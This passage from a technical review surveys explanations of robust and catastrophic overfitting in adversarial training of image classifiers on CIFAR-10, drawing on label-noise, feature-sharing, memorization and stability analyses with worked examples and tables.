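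Xing and colleagues' results support the first part of this argument. At each network's best epoch, robust training error was 6.2% at ε = 0.5/255, 7.7% at 1/255 and 12.8% at 2/255. Later epochs could remove at most this remaining error, so they had less to remove at small ε. Similarly, *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* found that most training images had a small loss under a weak adversary, which caused no overfitting.

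The hypothesis also matches the result with extra data better than ε* does. A larger training set is harder to fit, so it lowers both ε* and the interpolation threshold, which puts a run at 8/255 further above each. The run should then overfit more if overfitting grows with distance above ε*, but less if it shrinks with distance above the interpolation threshold. Rice and colleagues saw less overfitting with extra data.

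*Soften to Defend* reports that training on images with Gaussian noise or random pixel changes caused no overfitting, even when the noise was extremely large. In the 2021 bias-variance experiments, Gaussian noise produced a variance peak near the interpolation threshold, provided that the noise was new each time. If the noise in *Soften to Defend* was also new each time, a network can reach the limit of what it can fit without a late decline in test accuracy. The threshold might then determine when adversarial training overfits most, but something specific to attacks would have to cause the overfitting.

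None of the studies discussed so far both locates the interpolation threshold and measures robust overfitting at the same radii. Wei and colleagues come closest. They plot robust accuracy on training and test images throughout training at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, but give only test accuracy for 12/255 and 16/255. The 2021 experiments located the threshold, but their test results were mostly for unperturbed images. The question would be fairly easy to settle by recording both the final robust training error and the rise in robust test error at each radius.

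### Why single-step training can collapse

Catastrophic overfitting is much more abrupt and mainly affects networks trained against single-step attacks. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a perturbation size of 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD fell from about 40% to zero within one epoch. Accuracy on unperturbed images ended at 90%, and the network remained robust to the single-step attack used in training.

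A single attack step of size ε along the signs of the gradient finds the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball if the loss is a linear function of the image, but not necessarily if the loss is curved. Suppose that moving an image by t/255 in the attack direction raises the loss by 0.2t − 0.025t². The rise peaks at 0.4 when t = 4 and falls to zero at t = 8. With ε = 2/255, a single step reaches the largest rise available along that line, 0.3. With ε = 8/255, the step passes over the most harmful perturbations and ends where the loss is the same as for the original image, so the model is not trained on the harmful images halfway along the step.

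Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, connected the collapse to this loss of linearity. As You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it, their remedy adds a term to the training objective that increases

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big),$$

where η is a random perturbation. The cosine is 1 if the gradient points the same way at both places, as it would for a linear loss. A larger ball gives the gradient more room to change direction, so this account predicts that single-step training fails above some perturbation size.

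*SORA* illustrates the curved loss with a collapsed network trained at radius 8/255. The network's accuracy under a single-step attack dropped sharply at 2/255 but was still high at 6/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" because the network resists only perturbations of particular sizes. Some attacked images had a lower loss than the originals, which explains how accuracy under the training attack can exceed accuracy on unperturbed images.

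Keeping the gradients aligned helps but doesn't always prevent overfitting. Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's alignment method. With a cyclic learning rate, robust accuracy ended at 46.7%, close to its best value, but with 200 epochs and two sudden drops in the learning rate, it fell from 42.2% to 0.02%.

### The perturbation size at which collapse begins

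Xing and colleagues tested ε values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 to find the smallest at which single-step training collapses on CIFAR-10. Collapse began at 8/255 with all 50,000 training images and at 12/255 with 10,000. Because the grid is coarse, the true threshold could be between 4/255 and 8/255 for the full set, and between 8/255 and 12/255 for the smaller one.

This threshold in ε determines whether an abrupt change happens during training. Like ε*, it falls with more data. Xing and colleagues conclude that single-step training is safe below ε*, which fits their results. They also suggest using the onset of collapse to search for ε*, but this would not be very accurate, because collapse began at 16 times ε* with 50,000 images and at 3.6 times ε* with 10,000.

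The onset also depends on the attack. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the attack started from a random point, took a step shorter than ε, and then enlarged the total perturbation to the length of a full single-step attack. At ε = 8/255, every step size up to 0.75ε avoided collapse. At 12/255, steps of 0.25ε and 0.5ε avoided it, but 0.75ε did not. Since all the perturbations had the same length at a given ε, their direction must matter as well as their size.

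A network can collapse late in training, after a shorter run would have ended. Rice and colleagues trained a network to convergence with ε = 8/255 and a recommended step size of 10/255, and it eventually collapsed. With a step size of 7/255, it did not.

Li and colleagues avoided collapse at much larger radii by restricting the weight updates to a low-dimensional subspace, which they derived from checkpoints saved before overfitting began. Single-step training at 16/255 then ended with 51.2% robust accuracy against attacks of size 8/255, compared with 47.9% for training at 8/255. A network of this kind can therefore learn from single-step attacks at 8/255, even though training at that size usually collapses.

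### How catastrophic and robust overfitting differ

Rice and colleagues distinguish the two failures by running a stronger attack on the training images. This attack reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the collapsed network fails on training images as well as test images. It doesn't reveal robust overfitting, where the network does increasingly well on attacked training images and worse on attacked test images. The two can also occur separately. With a step size of 7/255, single-step training didn't collapse, but its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% late in training.

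*Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) disputes this distinction. It argues that robustness drops late in training because the training attack has become too weak, so the network underfits the true worst case. As evidence, it compares the training attack with a stronger one at each epoch. The difference in strength was small at first, then jumped at epoch 21, exactly when robustness dropped. For five-step PGD, the difference grew throughout training.

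A sudden jump like the one at epoch 21 looks like catastrophic overfitting, which researchers agree involves a failing attack. A weakened attack is a less convincing explanation for what Rice and colleagues found, because their test error rose under the same kind of attack they used in training. If that attack had weakened on all images, measured error would have fallen on both test and training images. It could still have weakened mainly on the training images, which would make the two explanations harder to separate.

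Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting may also share a cause. Li and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights separately for each training image and tracked the average size of these gradients during training. It stayed almost constant until catastrophic overfitting began, then rose sharply. It also rose sharply during robust overfitting. Training in the subspace kept the gradients small and prevented both problems, reducing the late fall in robust accuracy under multi-step training on CIFAR-10 from 8.2 points to 0.5. However, large gradients could be a symptom of both problems rather than their cause.

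### The collapse at the scale of single batches

Checkpoints in recent studies are frequent enough to show the collapse as it happens. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain single-step attacks of size 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, with most of the drop happening within about 75 batches. In three runs, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21.

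There was some warning before robustness dropped. Pan measured the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a ten-step PGD attack, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches beforehand. *SORA* tracks a similar quantity, the cosine between the gradient that creates the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already needs both gradients, so this takes almost no extra computation. In one run, the cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under single-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged.

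Images became vulnerable at different times. Of the held-out validation images that were robust at the start of Pan's observation window, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Those that failed early tended to have small margins in the healthy network, and images failed in a similar order in a second training run. The steep fall in average accuracy is therefore the fastest part of a more gradual process.

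Pan also compared the network's weights with their running average over training. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. So training reaches the collapsed network without crossing a barrier in the loss, and the loss has almost no gradient to bring it back.

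This suggests a simple repair, resetting the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. Pan tested it with a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in half the runs without resets and in none with them. The final accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. Resets failed for plain single-step training because the average eventually drifts there too.

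You and Lee also penalize changes in the network's outputs, but they derive the penalty from an upper bound on the loss. Let z be the network's vector of class scores on the clean image and Δ the change that the attack causes in it. Then

$$\ell(z+\Delta)\le \ell(z)+\Delta^\top\nabla_z\ell(z)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose a model gives two classes scores of (2, 0) and the first class is correct. The loss is 0.13. If an attack changes the scores to (1, 1), the loss rises to 0.69, and the bound is 0.87. Minimizing the bound made existing single-step methods more robust and made the loss smoother around the training images. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found. If a single step passes over the harmful part of the ball, as in the example with the curved loss, Δ can be close to zero at the perturbation it finds, while a multi-step attack still succeeds.

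Pan's batch-by-batch measurements are all at 8/255, so they show how a collapse develops but not how its timing changes with ε. Repeating them just above and below the smallest radius that causes collapse would show whether the gradients stay aligned at smaller radii or just lose alignment later in training.

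## Explanations of robust overfitting from labels and features

A good explanation of robust overfitting should cover both why late training hurts and why it hurts most near ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Several proposals attribute robust overfitting to the training data, either to the labels or to the features that a network uses to fit them.

### Labels that no longer fit the image

An attack makes a training image look less like its class, but the image keeps its original label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this has the same effect as putting wrong labels in the training set. A network that trains for long enough fits the wrong labels too. Its predictions then depend more on chance details of the training set, and test error rises.

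This can happen even if no image changes class. Suppose the label of an input is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score that the attacker can lower. At s = 2 the probability is 0.88. Lowering s by 0.5, 1 or 2 reduces it to 0.82, 0.73 or 0.50, respectively. Training still assigns labels as if the probability were 0.88, so the mismatch is 0.06, 0.15 or 0.38. If an attack reduced the probability of the recorded label from 1 to 0.9 for every training image, about 10% of the labels would in effect be wrong.

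Dong and colleagues derive a general lower bound on the mismatch. Let p(x) be the true probability of the recorded label at x, and let the attacker take a step of length ε in the direction in which p falls fastest. If the curvature of p is at most σ_M, then p falls by at least

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla p(x)\|-\tfrac12\,\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

To bound the slope, they start from the nearest input at which the label is certain. There p = 1, which is a maximum, so the slope is zero. If p changes at a rate of at most L, that input is at least (1 − p(x))/L away from x. If the curvature is at least σ_m in size along the way, the slope at x is at least σ_m(1 − p(x))/L. Dong and colleagues use half the fall in p as their lower bound, which gives

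$$\text{mismatch}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}\,\big(1-p(x)\big)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M .$$

Averaging this over the training set and subtracting a small sampling error gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels.

They describe this label noise as proportional to ε, but the bound supports that only for small ε. With σ_m = σ_M = L = 1 and an average p of 0.8, the bound is 0.1ε − 0.25ε², which peaks at 0.01 when ε = 0.2 and falls to zero at ε = 0.4. The true mismatch could keep rising, as it does in the example with the score s. If every training label is certain, the bound is never positive.

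The derivation also assumes that the attacker knows the true label probabilities. Dong and colleagues extend it to attacks on a trained network by proving that the network's predictions approximate those probabilities if many training images lie close together. With 50,000 images in ten classes and δ = 0.05, the sampling error in their theorem exceeds 1 unless fewer than about 700 balls cover the training set. CIFAR-10 images are much too spread out for so few balls of radius 8/255 to cover them, and larger balls increase another error term, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

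In the most informative experiment, Dong and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked each once using an already robust network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images in the standard way. The new network overfitted clearly at a large radius such as 16/255 and not at all at ε = 0. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255. So overfitting doesn't require the attack to adapt during training, and a large perturbation isn't enough to cause it. In adversarial training on a subset of the same size, overfitting depended on ε as expected. At 8/255, it also became milder when they kept only images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence.

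The frozen images must contain something harmful, which could be misleading features rather than wrong labels. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) reports that attacked training images carry "non-robust features" of the class that the attack pushes them towards. These are patterns that help a network classify images but that a small perturbation can change. If the network memorizes these patterns together with the original label, that would explain the frozen-image experiment equally well, without assuming that a change of 8/255 alters what the image really shows.

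Dong and colleagues also tried to repair the labels. They trained one network adversarially, then trained another on a blend of the original labels and the first network's softened predictions, using validation data to choose the blend. For an 18-layer network at 8/255, this cut the late rise in robust error under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100. The final robust error on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.6% to 51.2%. These are large improvements, but other explanations also predict that softer labels should help.

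If label noise grows with ε, overfitting should get steadily worse. The measurements match this prediction up to ε = 8/255, but overfitting is milder at larger ε.

### A second descent late in training

In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again over the epochs, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues saw a different double descent, which appeared when they varied network width. If attacks create label noise, adversarial training should also show epoch-wise double descent.

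Dong and colleagues looked for double descent by training for far longer than usual, typically 1,000 epochs, at ε = 8/255 with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. In a 28-layer network with width factor 5, robust test error fell, rose, and eventually fell again. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it kept falling. Ordinary training with noisy labels depends on network size in the same way. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent, and that earlier experiments missed the second descent because training stopped too soon.

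The second descent also appeared in other architectures and with learning rates that followed a cosine curve or rose and then fell. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate dropped suddenly by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 500, perhaps because the rate became too small for the network to change much. Most studies of robust overfitting use sudden drops and stop at 200 epochs, so they would show only the rise that precedes the second descent.

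A second descent in the error strengthens the comparison with label noise, but it doesn't show that wrong labels cause robust overfitting. It also isn't a reason to give up early stopping, because the error may not return to its first minimum when it falls again.

The effect of network size suggests why overfitting might become milder at very large ε. In the 2021 bias-variance experiments, increasing ε had much the same effect as narrowing the network, so a wide network trained at a large enough ε might behave like the small network that never overfitted. The label-noise account could then still hold above 8/255, but this explanation is inferred from two separate sets of experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

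### Easy examples and hard examples

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Chaojian Yu and colleagues argue that robust overfitting happens because the network keeps fitting training images that have become too easy. As the network grows more robust, an attack of fixed size raises the loss on many images by less and less.

They had noticed that networks trained at small radii, which did not overfit, had small losses on most training images, while networks trained at large radii had a mixture of small and large losses. The large losses could be harmful, since they were mostly absent in the networks that did not overfit. Alternatively, the small losses could be harmful when the attack is strong, because a strong attack should produce large losses.

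Chaojian Yu and colleagues removed images by their loss while training 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. Removing small-loss images throughout training eliminated the decline in robust accuracy, while removing large-loss images at epoch 100, just before overfitting begins, left it largely intact. They got similar results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ℓ2 attacks and with a wider network. Most of the damage came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, rather than from images whose loss was already small.

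Dropping every image as soon as its loss is small prevents the network from fitting any image closely, somewhat like early stopping applied to one image at a time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that overfitting requires close fitting, but weaker evidence that easy images are harmful in themselves.

Their remedy based on this idea sets a minimum loss of 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and treats any image below it as small-loss. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of only 22%, so the category includes most images the network classifies correctly. One version scales small losses up to the minimum. For example, an image with a 90% probability for the correct class has a loss of 0.11, which the method multiplies by 14. The other version perturbs the network's weights to raise the small losses.

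| Method | Best robust error, PGD | Late rise, PGD (points) | Best robust error, AutoAttack | Late rise, AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 7.9 | 52.0% | 5.9 |
| Loss scaling | 43.1% | 0.0 | 71.9% | 1.2 |
| Weight perturbation | 41.5% | 0.8 | 49.3% | 0.4 |

Loss scaling almost removed the late rise but left the network far less robust under AutoAttack, so a small rise alone doesn't show that a remedy works. Weight perturbation led to a smaller rise and a more robust network than loss scaling did.

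Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute robust overfitting to hard training images instead. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 of the 18-layer networks failed on the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, all 60 failed on the same 1,559, so these images are hard relative to a network's capacity and not simply mislabelled. Lee and Chung then varied the share of these images in the training set from 0% to 20%, and overfitting got worse as the share increased.

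The two findings would be consistent if the images that become easy after epoch 100 are mostly hard ones that the network has started to memorize. But then removing the large-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped, and it did not. The difference in selection methods might explain this, since Chaojian Yu and colleagues used the losses from a single run, while Lee and Chung used agreement among 60 networks. An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues supports Lee and Chung's finding, because robust accuracy improved when they removed the hardest images after 100 epochs.

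Small losses can't be the whole cause, since at 2/255 most training images have them and overfitting is mild. Overfitting seems to depend on how the network achieved the small losses. The small-loss account therefore gives no threshold in ε, though it does fit the milder overfitting above 8/255, where fewer images ever become easy.

### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that late adversarial training is harmful because the network stops relying on features shared between classes. Detecting wheels, for example, helps a network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. While the loss is large, shared features reduce it and the network learns them. Once the loss is fairly small, the extra score for the wrong class is the main thing keeping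 it from falling further, so the network relies less and less on these features. This lowers the training loss but discards information that helped the network resist attacks on new images.

To measure this, they look at the last layer of the network, which computes the score of class i by multiplying each feature g_k(x) by a weight W_ik and adding up the results. The list of these products shows how much each feature contributes to the score. They average the lists over attacked test images of class i to get a vector A_i, then compare classes by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

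$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0).$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. Suppose three features detect wheels, car roofs and truck beds, with contributions of (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for trucks. The cosine between these two vectors is 0.8. If the wheel feature's contribution drops to 0.5 for both classes, the cosine falls to 0.2.

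With ten classes the sum has 90 terms, so CAS is at most 90. Wei and colleagues measured it in 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10:

| ε | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at the most robust epoch | CAS at the end | Fall from the most robust epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rises to 0.28 and then drops to 0.10. At larger radii, it falls from a lower peak to almost the same value. Wei and colleagues explain that overfitting is milder at these radii because the network has less to forget. At 2/255, they found no significant difference between the most robust network and the final one.

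Their Theorem 1 gives this idea a threshold in ε. It uses three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature in common with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its value is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model puts weight w₁ on every exclusive feature and w₂ on every shared one, and neither weight can be negative. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the right score under the worst ℓ∞ attack, plus a penalty λ/2 times the squared weights. Its average works out as

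$$(2\varepsilon-\mu)\,w_1+\Big(2\varepsilon-\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(w_1^2+w_2^2\big).$$

The extra term σ/√π arises because each rival class has a shared feature in its favour, and the attacker benefits from whichever of the two happens to be larger. Minimizing the loss gives w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ, which is positive for every ε below μ/2. The weight on shared features is positive only below

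$$\varepsilon_0=\frac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big).$$

With μ = σ = λ = 1, the threshold ε₀ is about 0.22. At ε = 0.1 the weights are 0.80 and 0.24, and at ε = 0.3 they are 0.40 and zero.

Dropping the shared features reduces accuracy under attack. A companion theorem proves that raising w₂ towards w₁ always makes the correct class more likely to outscore any given wrong class. At ε = 0.1, the correct class scores lower than a given wrong class 21% of the time if w₂ = 0, 16% with the trained weights and 13% if w₂ = w₁. Training still underweights the shared features because it minimizes an average difference in scores, not the number of errors.

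Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share β of the label, raises the threshold. In this example, β = 0.1 raises it from 0.22 to 0.27. The theory therefore also predicts that soft labels reduce robust overfitting, so Dong and colleagues' success with them is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

The theorem concerns the weights that minimize the loss, and its model can't reproduce how networks learn shared features and later discard them during training. The loss is a separate quadratic in each weight, so gradient descent with a small step size moves each weight steadily towards its final value. Starting from zero, w₂ either rises and stays up or never rises. The evidence that networks discard shared features comes entirely from measurements such as CAS, which show that similarity and robust accuracy fall together, but not which causes the other. The theorem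 also predicts only that shared features matter less as ε grows. Explaining the peak in overfitting near 8/255 requires the additional claim that these features are hard to learn when ε is very large.

### Three stages of learning signal and noise

Li and Li derive a sequence in time mathematically, for the artificial images of one informative patch and several noise patches. The informative patch is yαw*, where y = ±1 is the label, w* is a fixed direction and α is the signal strength. The noise has standard deviation σ_p in each of d coordinates and is perpendicular to w*. The network applies m filters w_r to every patch, raises each response to an odd power q such as 3, and adds the results. Apart from a constant factor, its score for the correct label of image i is

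$$\alpha^q\,U+V_i,\qquad U=\sum_r (w_r\cdot w^*)^q .$$

V_i is the network's response to the noise in image i. An attack of size ε on the informative patch reduces the score to (α − ε)^q U + V_i. The training loss is a weighted mixture of the losses on clean and attacked images.

Training then goes through three stages:

1. The signal grows. Every image contains the same signal, so they all push U in the same direction, whereas each image's noise gets a push mainly from that image. After about 1/(ηα^q σ₀) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ₀ the size of the initial weights, α^q U is large enough to classify clean images.
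2. The signal stalls. Clean images now have a small loss and contribute little to the updates. Attacked images still have a large loss, but they contain so little signal that they barely increase U.
3. The noise takes over. The network can reduce the loss on attacked training images only through V_i. For q = 3, this takes about N/(ησ₀σ_p³d^(3/2)) steps with N training images.

By the end of training, the network classifies clean test images by their signal and attacked training images by their memorized noise. An attacked test image has neither a usable signal nor noise the network has memorized. Li and Li prove that standard test error and robust training error both tend to zero as the dimension grows, while robust test error is at least about one half.

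They checked this with 20 training images, d = 100, α = 10 and σ_p = 1. With their other settings, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas place signal growth at about step 1 and noise memorization at about step 20, well within the run's 100 steps. The final network had 1.5% standard test error and 0% robust training error, but 82.5% robust test error.

That last number needs careful interpretation because the run used ε = 10, which equals the signal strength. At that radius an attacker can make the two classes identical, so no classifier can have a robust test error below 50%. The theorem assumes a slightly smaller ε, at which a perfectly robust classifier exists.

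Li and Li also use "robust overfitting" to mean a large gap between robust training error and robust test error. The theorem proves that this gap exists but not that robust test error rises late in training, because the attack leaves so little of the signal that robust test error may never have been low.

The order of the stages depends on how the data is modeled. In the synthetic-data run from *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), each image contained both robust and non-robust features. The network first learned mainly the non-robust features, reaching perfect standard accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, it began to learn the robust features, and robust accuracy rose. This is also a phase transition in training time, but here longer training improves robustness.

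### How much signal the attack leaves

Li and Li set ε to α(1 − 1/√d), up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, ε is 0.9α for d = 100 and 0.99α for d = 10,000. With q = 3, the attack reduces the signal's contribution to the score by a factor of a thousand when d = 100 and a million when d = 10,000. At ε = 0.5α, the factor would be eight. The proof therefore describes stages of training at a single, extreme perturbation size and does not establish a threshold in ε.

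The proofs of benign overfitting apply at smaller radii, where a substantial part of the signal remains, so they don't contradict Li and Li's result. Together, the results suggest that fitting the training set changes from harmless to harmful somewhere between these ranges of ε.

The growth rates in Li and Li's lemmas give a rough idea of where that might be, although they don't derive a threshold themselves. For the signal to recover from the second stage, it must grow on attacked images before the noise does. With q = 3, that takes about α/(η(α − ε)³) steps. Setting this equal to the time needed to memorize the noise gives

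$$(\alpha-\varepsilon)^3\approx\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_p^3\,d^{3/2}}{N}.$$

For the values in their run, with σ₀ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5, so the signal should dominate the noise only if ε is below about 8.3. Constant factors could change this threshold considerably. More training data would move it closer to α, which is consistent with the milder overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw after adding 500,000 images.

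Lee and Chung provide a more rigorous comparison, using almost the same data and network but allowing any ε between the noise level σ_p and the signal strength α. If every training image contains a signal that the network can represent, the network learns it, its response to noise stays at the initial level, and robust test error tends to zero. But if a few images, at most about log d, carry a different signal that the network can't represent, the loss on those images stays high after the network has learned everything else, so the network memorizes their noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorized noise in new images, raising robust test error to about one half or more.

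In Lee and Chung's model, overfitting at moderate ε comes from a few images that the network can't learn properly, whereas at Li and Li's ε the attack makes every image impossible to learn properly. Lee and Chung's model is also closer to what happens in practice, because the network learns the signal well before it memorizes noise, which leaves time for a robust checkpoint in between. The number of unlearnable images at a given ε is an assumption of the model, not a prediction, though it presumably grows with ε.

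Lee and Chung's theory also covers distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an already robust "teacher". A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable images forces the network to memorize them, while an uncertain one does not. They compared one teacher of each kind across five distillation methods. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points late in training with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that soft labels help mostly on the images that a network can't learn.

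### Why memorizing can be cheaper than learning

Li and Li also ask why a network would memorize attacked images when a robust classifier exists, and answer by comparing how many parameters each requires. A network of moderate size that classifies clean images well can be made to output the recorded label throughout the ball around each training image by adding roughly ND parameters, for N images with D values each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million. The construction is much like that of Shi and colleagues, with a local correction around every training image. By contrast, Li and Li prove that for some data distributions, any network with low robust test error needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D.

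The exponential figure is a worst case, and photographs may be far easier. The argument also gives little reason for overfitting to vary with ε, because memorization takes about the same number of parameters at 2/255 as at 8/255, provided that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart.

Their experiments show how abruptly network size can matter at a fixed ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a small convolutional network enlarged up to eightfold still gave every image the same label, with a robust training error of 88.3%. Enlarged twelvefold, it had an error of 0.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the change was more gradual:

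| Width factor of WideResNet-34 | Robust training error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
| 2 | 20.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

By the 2% criterion from the bias-variance experiments, a perturbation size of 8/255 is just above the robust interpolation threshold for width 5 and below it for width 10. As the networks grew, the robust generalization gap stayed large at first and then narrowed, so the networks did not use the extra capacity only for memorization.

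Li and Li also looked for memorization directly by measuring how steeply the loss changes around an image. After adversarial training, the loss around training images was flat inside the training radius and steep just outside it, which is the pattern local corrections would produce. During a 15-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the steepest slope inside the radius fell for training images and rose for test images.

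## Explanations of robust overfitting from optimization and stability

A network that memorizes its training images depends heavily on which images are in the training set. Algorithmic stability measures this dependence by how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Other explanations of robust overfitting are based on how the attacks change during training or on the curvature of the loss.

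### Stability and the generalization gap

Let S be a training set of n examples and S′ the same set with one example replaced. A training algorithm is uniformly stable at level s if, for every such pair and every test example, the expected losses of the models trained on S and S′ differ by at most s. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that the expected generalization gap is then also at most s. This holds because training and test examples differ only in whether they were used for training, so the expected gap is the average change in a test example's loss when it is swapped into the training set.

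We can bound s for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by comparing two runs, one on S and one on S′, that pick the same position in the training set at each step. Usually that position holds the same example in both sets, and if the loss is convex and smooth and the step size α is small, the step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the position where S and S′ differ, and the distance can grow by up to 2Lα, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the weights. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2LαT/n and the gap is at most 2L²αT/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

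### How the attack makes the loss less smooth

Adversarial training breaks the assumption about shared steps. In a model with one weight w and loss −ywx, the worst attack of size ε raises the loss to −ywx + ε|w|. The gradient with respect to w is then −yx − ε when w is negative and −yx + ε when w is positive, so two almost identical weights on either side of zero can have gradients 2ε apart.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bound this jump for a general loss. Two similar weight vectors can have different worst-case inputs, but both inputs lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the input at a rate of at most L_z, the attack adds at most 2L_zε to the difference between the two gradients. A shared step can therefore push the runs apart by up to 2αL_zε.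 For a convex loss this gives

$$\text{robust generalization gap}\ \le\ L\Big(2L_z\varepsilon+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

At ε = 0, this bound equals the one for clean training. The new term grows with ε and the length of training but does not shrink with n, because the runs can move apart at every step, not only at the rare steps that use different examples. An earlier stability bound by Xing, Song and Cheng had the same value at every ε.

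The extra term also appears in later work. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) builds on the same framework, and *PRBench* (2025) derives a bound for non-convex losses where the term grows as a power of T when step sizes shrink as c/t. Xiao and colleagues also construct convex losses for which the distance between the two sets of weights is at least of order L_zεα√T, so no proof under these assumptions can remove the term entirely. The construction is an artificial piecewise linear function with at least as many parameters as training steps, and it shows that the weights separate but not that test error rises.

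### When the bound says to stop

To bound the test loss itself, Xiao and colleagues add a bound on how far training is from the lowest possible training loss. That part falls with T while the stability part rises. With a fixed step size, the sum is smallest at

$$T^*=\frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{2LL_z\varepsilon+2L^2/n}},$$

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With L = L_z = 1, D = 10, α = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, T* is about 158,000 steps for clean training, 8,000 at ε = 2/255 and 4,000 at 8/255. So the theory links the onset to ε, with a fourfold increase in ε roughly halving the best stopping time. Nobody knows the constants for a real network, though, and a bound can start to rise while the error is still falling.

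To match the theory, they trained networks with a constant learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with perturbation radii ε from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε. The decline was roughly proportional to T at small ε and closer to √T at large ε, which are the rates in their upper and lower bounds.

The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes. Under the usual learning-rate schedule, which drops the rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200, about 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs. The bound therefore almost stops growing just when robust test error normally starts to rise. It also implies that more data hardly helps, whereas Rice and colleagues saw much less overfitting with 500,000 extra images.

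The bound is also too loose to predict an error. Even with L = L_z = 1, it is about 260 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, while assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

### Expansive attacks

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that the 2L_zε term is the same for every attack that stays inside the ball, so it can't explain why some attacks cause more overfitting than others. They measure instead how strongly an attack reacts to a change in the weights. Let J(x; y, w) be the attacked version of image x, with label y, for a network with weights w. The expansiveness of J is

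$$q_c(J)=\sup_{\|w-w'\|>c}\frac{\|J(x;y,w)-J(x;y,w')\|_2}{\|w-w'\|_2},$$

with the supremum also taken over all images and labels. Leaving out weights closer together than c keeps the ratio finite for attacks that jump.

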